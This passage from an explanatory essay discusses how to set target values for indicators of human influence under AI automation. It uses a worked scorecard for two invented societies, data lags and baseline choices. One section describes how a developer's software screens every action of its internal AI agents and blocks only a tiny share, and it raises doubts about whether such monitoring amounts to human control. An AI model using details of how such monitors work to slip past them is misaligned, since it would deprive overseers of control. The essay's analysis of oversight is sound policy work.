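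The survey has had three rounds, in 2021, 2023 and 2025, and whoever sets the target would have to defend choosing one of them. Only the 2021 round predates the wide use of chatbots, which began at the end of 2022. But many governments were restricting daily life in 2021 because of the pandemic, so people may have felt less heard than usual. The 2025 round covers more countries, and the improvement in views of responsiveness suggests it would give the stricter target, which is safer if the aim is to notice a decline. Anyone who thinks AI had already weakened people's influence by 2025 would object to using that round, though the survey gives little support for their view. The OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026) uses the 2025 round to examine how far people feel able to influence decisions and what stops them taking part, so researchers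 could also check whether a high score reflects real opportunities.

### Two societies on one scorecard

An invented scorecard for two societies combines the three kinds of target. All the lower bounds are 0, so each score is the value divided by the target, times 100.

| Measure | Target value | Society X | Score | Society Y | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused claimants who can reach an official (%) | 100 | 95 | 95.0 | 70 | 70.0 |
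| Normal work that staff can do without AI (%) | 80 | 30 | 37.5 | 65 | 81.3 |
| People who feel they have a say (%) | 70 | 65 | 92.9 | 50 | 71.4 |
| **Plain average** | | | **75.1** | | 74.2 |
| **Geometric mean** | | | 69.2 | | **74.1** |
| **Plain average if the third target value is 100** | | | 65.8 | | **67.1** |

Society X leads on the plain average. Its people can appeal and feel heard, but most public services would stop if the AI stopped. In Society Y, people are less content and find it harder to appeal, but they could run about two-thirds of their services without AI. The geometric mean gives X's weak result more weight, which puts Y ahead.

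Y also leads on the plain average if the statisticians decide that everyone should feel heard and raise the third target value from 70 to 100. Each percentage point then earns 1 point instead of 1.43, so X's lead of 15 percentage points on that measure counts for less. The two societies tie at a target value of 80, and X leads only between about 62 and 80. Lowering the target value below 65 raises only Y's score, because X already has full marks.

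The target value for running without AI matters as much. If planners prepare for an eight-week breakdown instead of a ten-week one, the target drops from 80 to 75, and Y moves ahead of X by less than a tenth of a point. X ranks lower after the statisticians relax the standard it fails, as in the example of women's seats in parliament.

The geometric mean avoids this problem when the lower bounds are 0 and neither society has passed a target value. Changing a target value then multiplies both societies' geometric means by the same number, so their order can't change. With the third target value at 100, the geometric means are 61.4 for X and 65.8 for Y, and Y leads by the same proportion as before. But SDSN's lower bounds are usually above 0, so switching to the geometric mean would not make its ranking independent of its target values.

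Multiplying the scores also suits human influence better than adding them, because an official who can only repeat what the AI concluded is not much use to a claimant. A high score for appeals therefore shouldn't make up for a low score on running without AI. Suppose the first two measures describe the same office. In X, 95 per cent of refused claimants can reach an official, but the staff can judge only 30 per cent of cases without the AI's help. If claimants' chances of reaching an official are unrelated to whether staff can judge their cases, 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5 per cent of refused claimants get a review by someone who can judge the case independently. In Y the figure is 0.70 × 0.65 = 45.5 per cent.

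By this reasoning Y's people have more influence over that office, even though fewer of them feel they have a say. Averaging only each society's two worst scores, much as SDSN does for its colours, also puts Y first, with 70.7 to X's 65.2. A dashboard would do better to print the three scores side by side, because a reader who sees 95, 37.5 and 92.9 can tell which measure X does badly on.

### Slow statistics and fast AI

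Lafortune and colleagues wrote in 2018 that official SDG data usually lag two to three years behind their report, and for 56 per cent of the indicators in that year's edition the figures predated the goals. International organisations need the time to check that figures are comparable. SDSN still warns that its 2026 edition may not fully capture the effects of recent wars. Such delays matter little for an indicator like child mortality, which changes slowly in most countries.

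AI can change an organisation much faster. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised it, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. Reuters, in KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the starting point as 1 per cent in March. Either way, the share rose from almost nothing to a quarter in about half a year. With a lag of two to three years, a statistical office would publish the August 2026 figure in 2028 or 2029.

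A company that builds AI is probably among the fastest to adopt it, while procurement rules, old computers and trade unions slow adoption in a benefits office. The 26 per cent figure also measures only adoption, so it doesn't show whether people have lost influence over the work. Still, the tools an office can buy are improving quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the length of the tasks AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year.

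Old data also make it hard to know whether a country meets a target value. Suppose staff lose the ability to do 10 per cent of the normal work each year, and the latest figures are two years old. A country whose last figure was 80 may be at 60 today. Only a country that was at 100 can be confident that it still meets a target of 80. At that rate of decline, getting newer figures would help more than arguing over whether the target should be 75 or 80.

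Companies can supply figures within weeks, but outsiders can't easily check them. METR's evaluators had far more access than usual for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic still removed from the published version most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so that it wouldn't speed up other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

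A figure showing that checks happen quickly can also suggest more human control than there is. According to Reuters, Anthropic screens every action its agents take on its main internal platform before they carry it out. Software must do nearly all of this screening, because there were more than a billion decisions in August, or over 370 a second. The 100 per cent coverage therefore doesn't meet a universal floor for human review. The screening blocked about one action in 47,000, roughly 21,000 in the month. Nobody can tell whether that is reassuring without knowing how many it should have blocked.

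*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of whether oversight keeps pace with automation and of how much research spending goes to capital, because existing data, mostly tests of what AI models can do, may not reflect how far automation has gone in practice. Public offices could quickly publish similar figures from records they already keep. A benefits office knows every evening how many refusals it sent, how many people appealed and how many appeals succeeded. An independent auditor could check those records without revealing anything that would help a rival company. A survey of whether people have a say will always be slower, so it should not be the only warning.

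### The case against any target

There is a good case for publishing the measures without target values. People disagree about how much delegation is good, and more data won't necessarily settle it. One patient wants a doctor to make the final decision, and another would rather have whichever of the doctor and the AI is right more often. Sienicki and Sienicki describe human agency on a scale from 0 to 1 but treat it only as shorthand, because someone has to judge which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Their scale also doesn't specify how influence is distributed among people. A target value of 70 depends on the same judgements, but most readers won't notice them.

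A score may also treat useful automation as a loss. Suppose an office's staff handled 1,000 claims a week before it bought AI. With AI the office handles 3,000, and the staff could still do 1,000 without it. On the scorecard they can do 33 per cent of the normal work, far below the target of 80, although they have lost no ability and 2,000 more people get an answer every week. The low score is a warning that those 2,000 people would have to wait if the AI broke down. But an office whose staff once handled 3,000 claims and have lost the skill to do more than 1,000 would get the same score.

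Comparing each office with its own past would distinguish them, since the first would be at 100 per cent of its old level and the second at 33. This is the strongest argument for using a recorded past level as the target. It also doesn't require anyone to describe an ideal society. People who can't agree whether 60 or 90 is the right value may still agree that a drop from 70 to 40 in three years needs an explanation.

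A target based on a past baseline works best for labour's share of national income. Kulveit and colleagues report that this share has stayed at around 60 per cent in the United States for over a century. The choice of baseline year therefore hardly matters, and a fall to 45 per cent would break with several generations' experience.

For most other measures, somebody has to choose the past level too. In the ten-country example, changing the date alone moved one country's score from 17.9 to 53.6. The choice is harder for human decision-making in benefits offices. Officials took every decision before automation, so the past level is 100 per cent, and a dashboard that used it as the standard would count all automation as a loss. The past may also have been unfair. If officials in the baseline year routinely turned away people who couldn't fill in the forms, matching that year is a poor aim. Choosing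 a baseline means judging that things were acceptable then, which is much the same judgement as choosing a target value.

A dashboard could instead let its readers choose the target. The OECD's Better Life Index, which compares well-being across countries, lets users decide how much each part counts. Lafortune and colleagues rejected this for the SDG Index because few people know all the subjects it covers and because governments might pick the goals that are easiest for them. They thought it could suit measures of well-being, where everyone has direct experience. People also have direct experience of being heard by an office or a government, so readers could set the target for having a say themselves and see that X leads with a target of 70 and Y with a target of 90.

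This has a drawback if Kulveit and colleagues are right that AI may shape what people want, since people might choose a lower target every year as they get used to AI. The dashboard should therefore keep showing earlier choices. It should not let readers lower the floor for appeals, because people who are happy with automated decisions can't give up someone else's chance to contest one.
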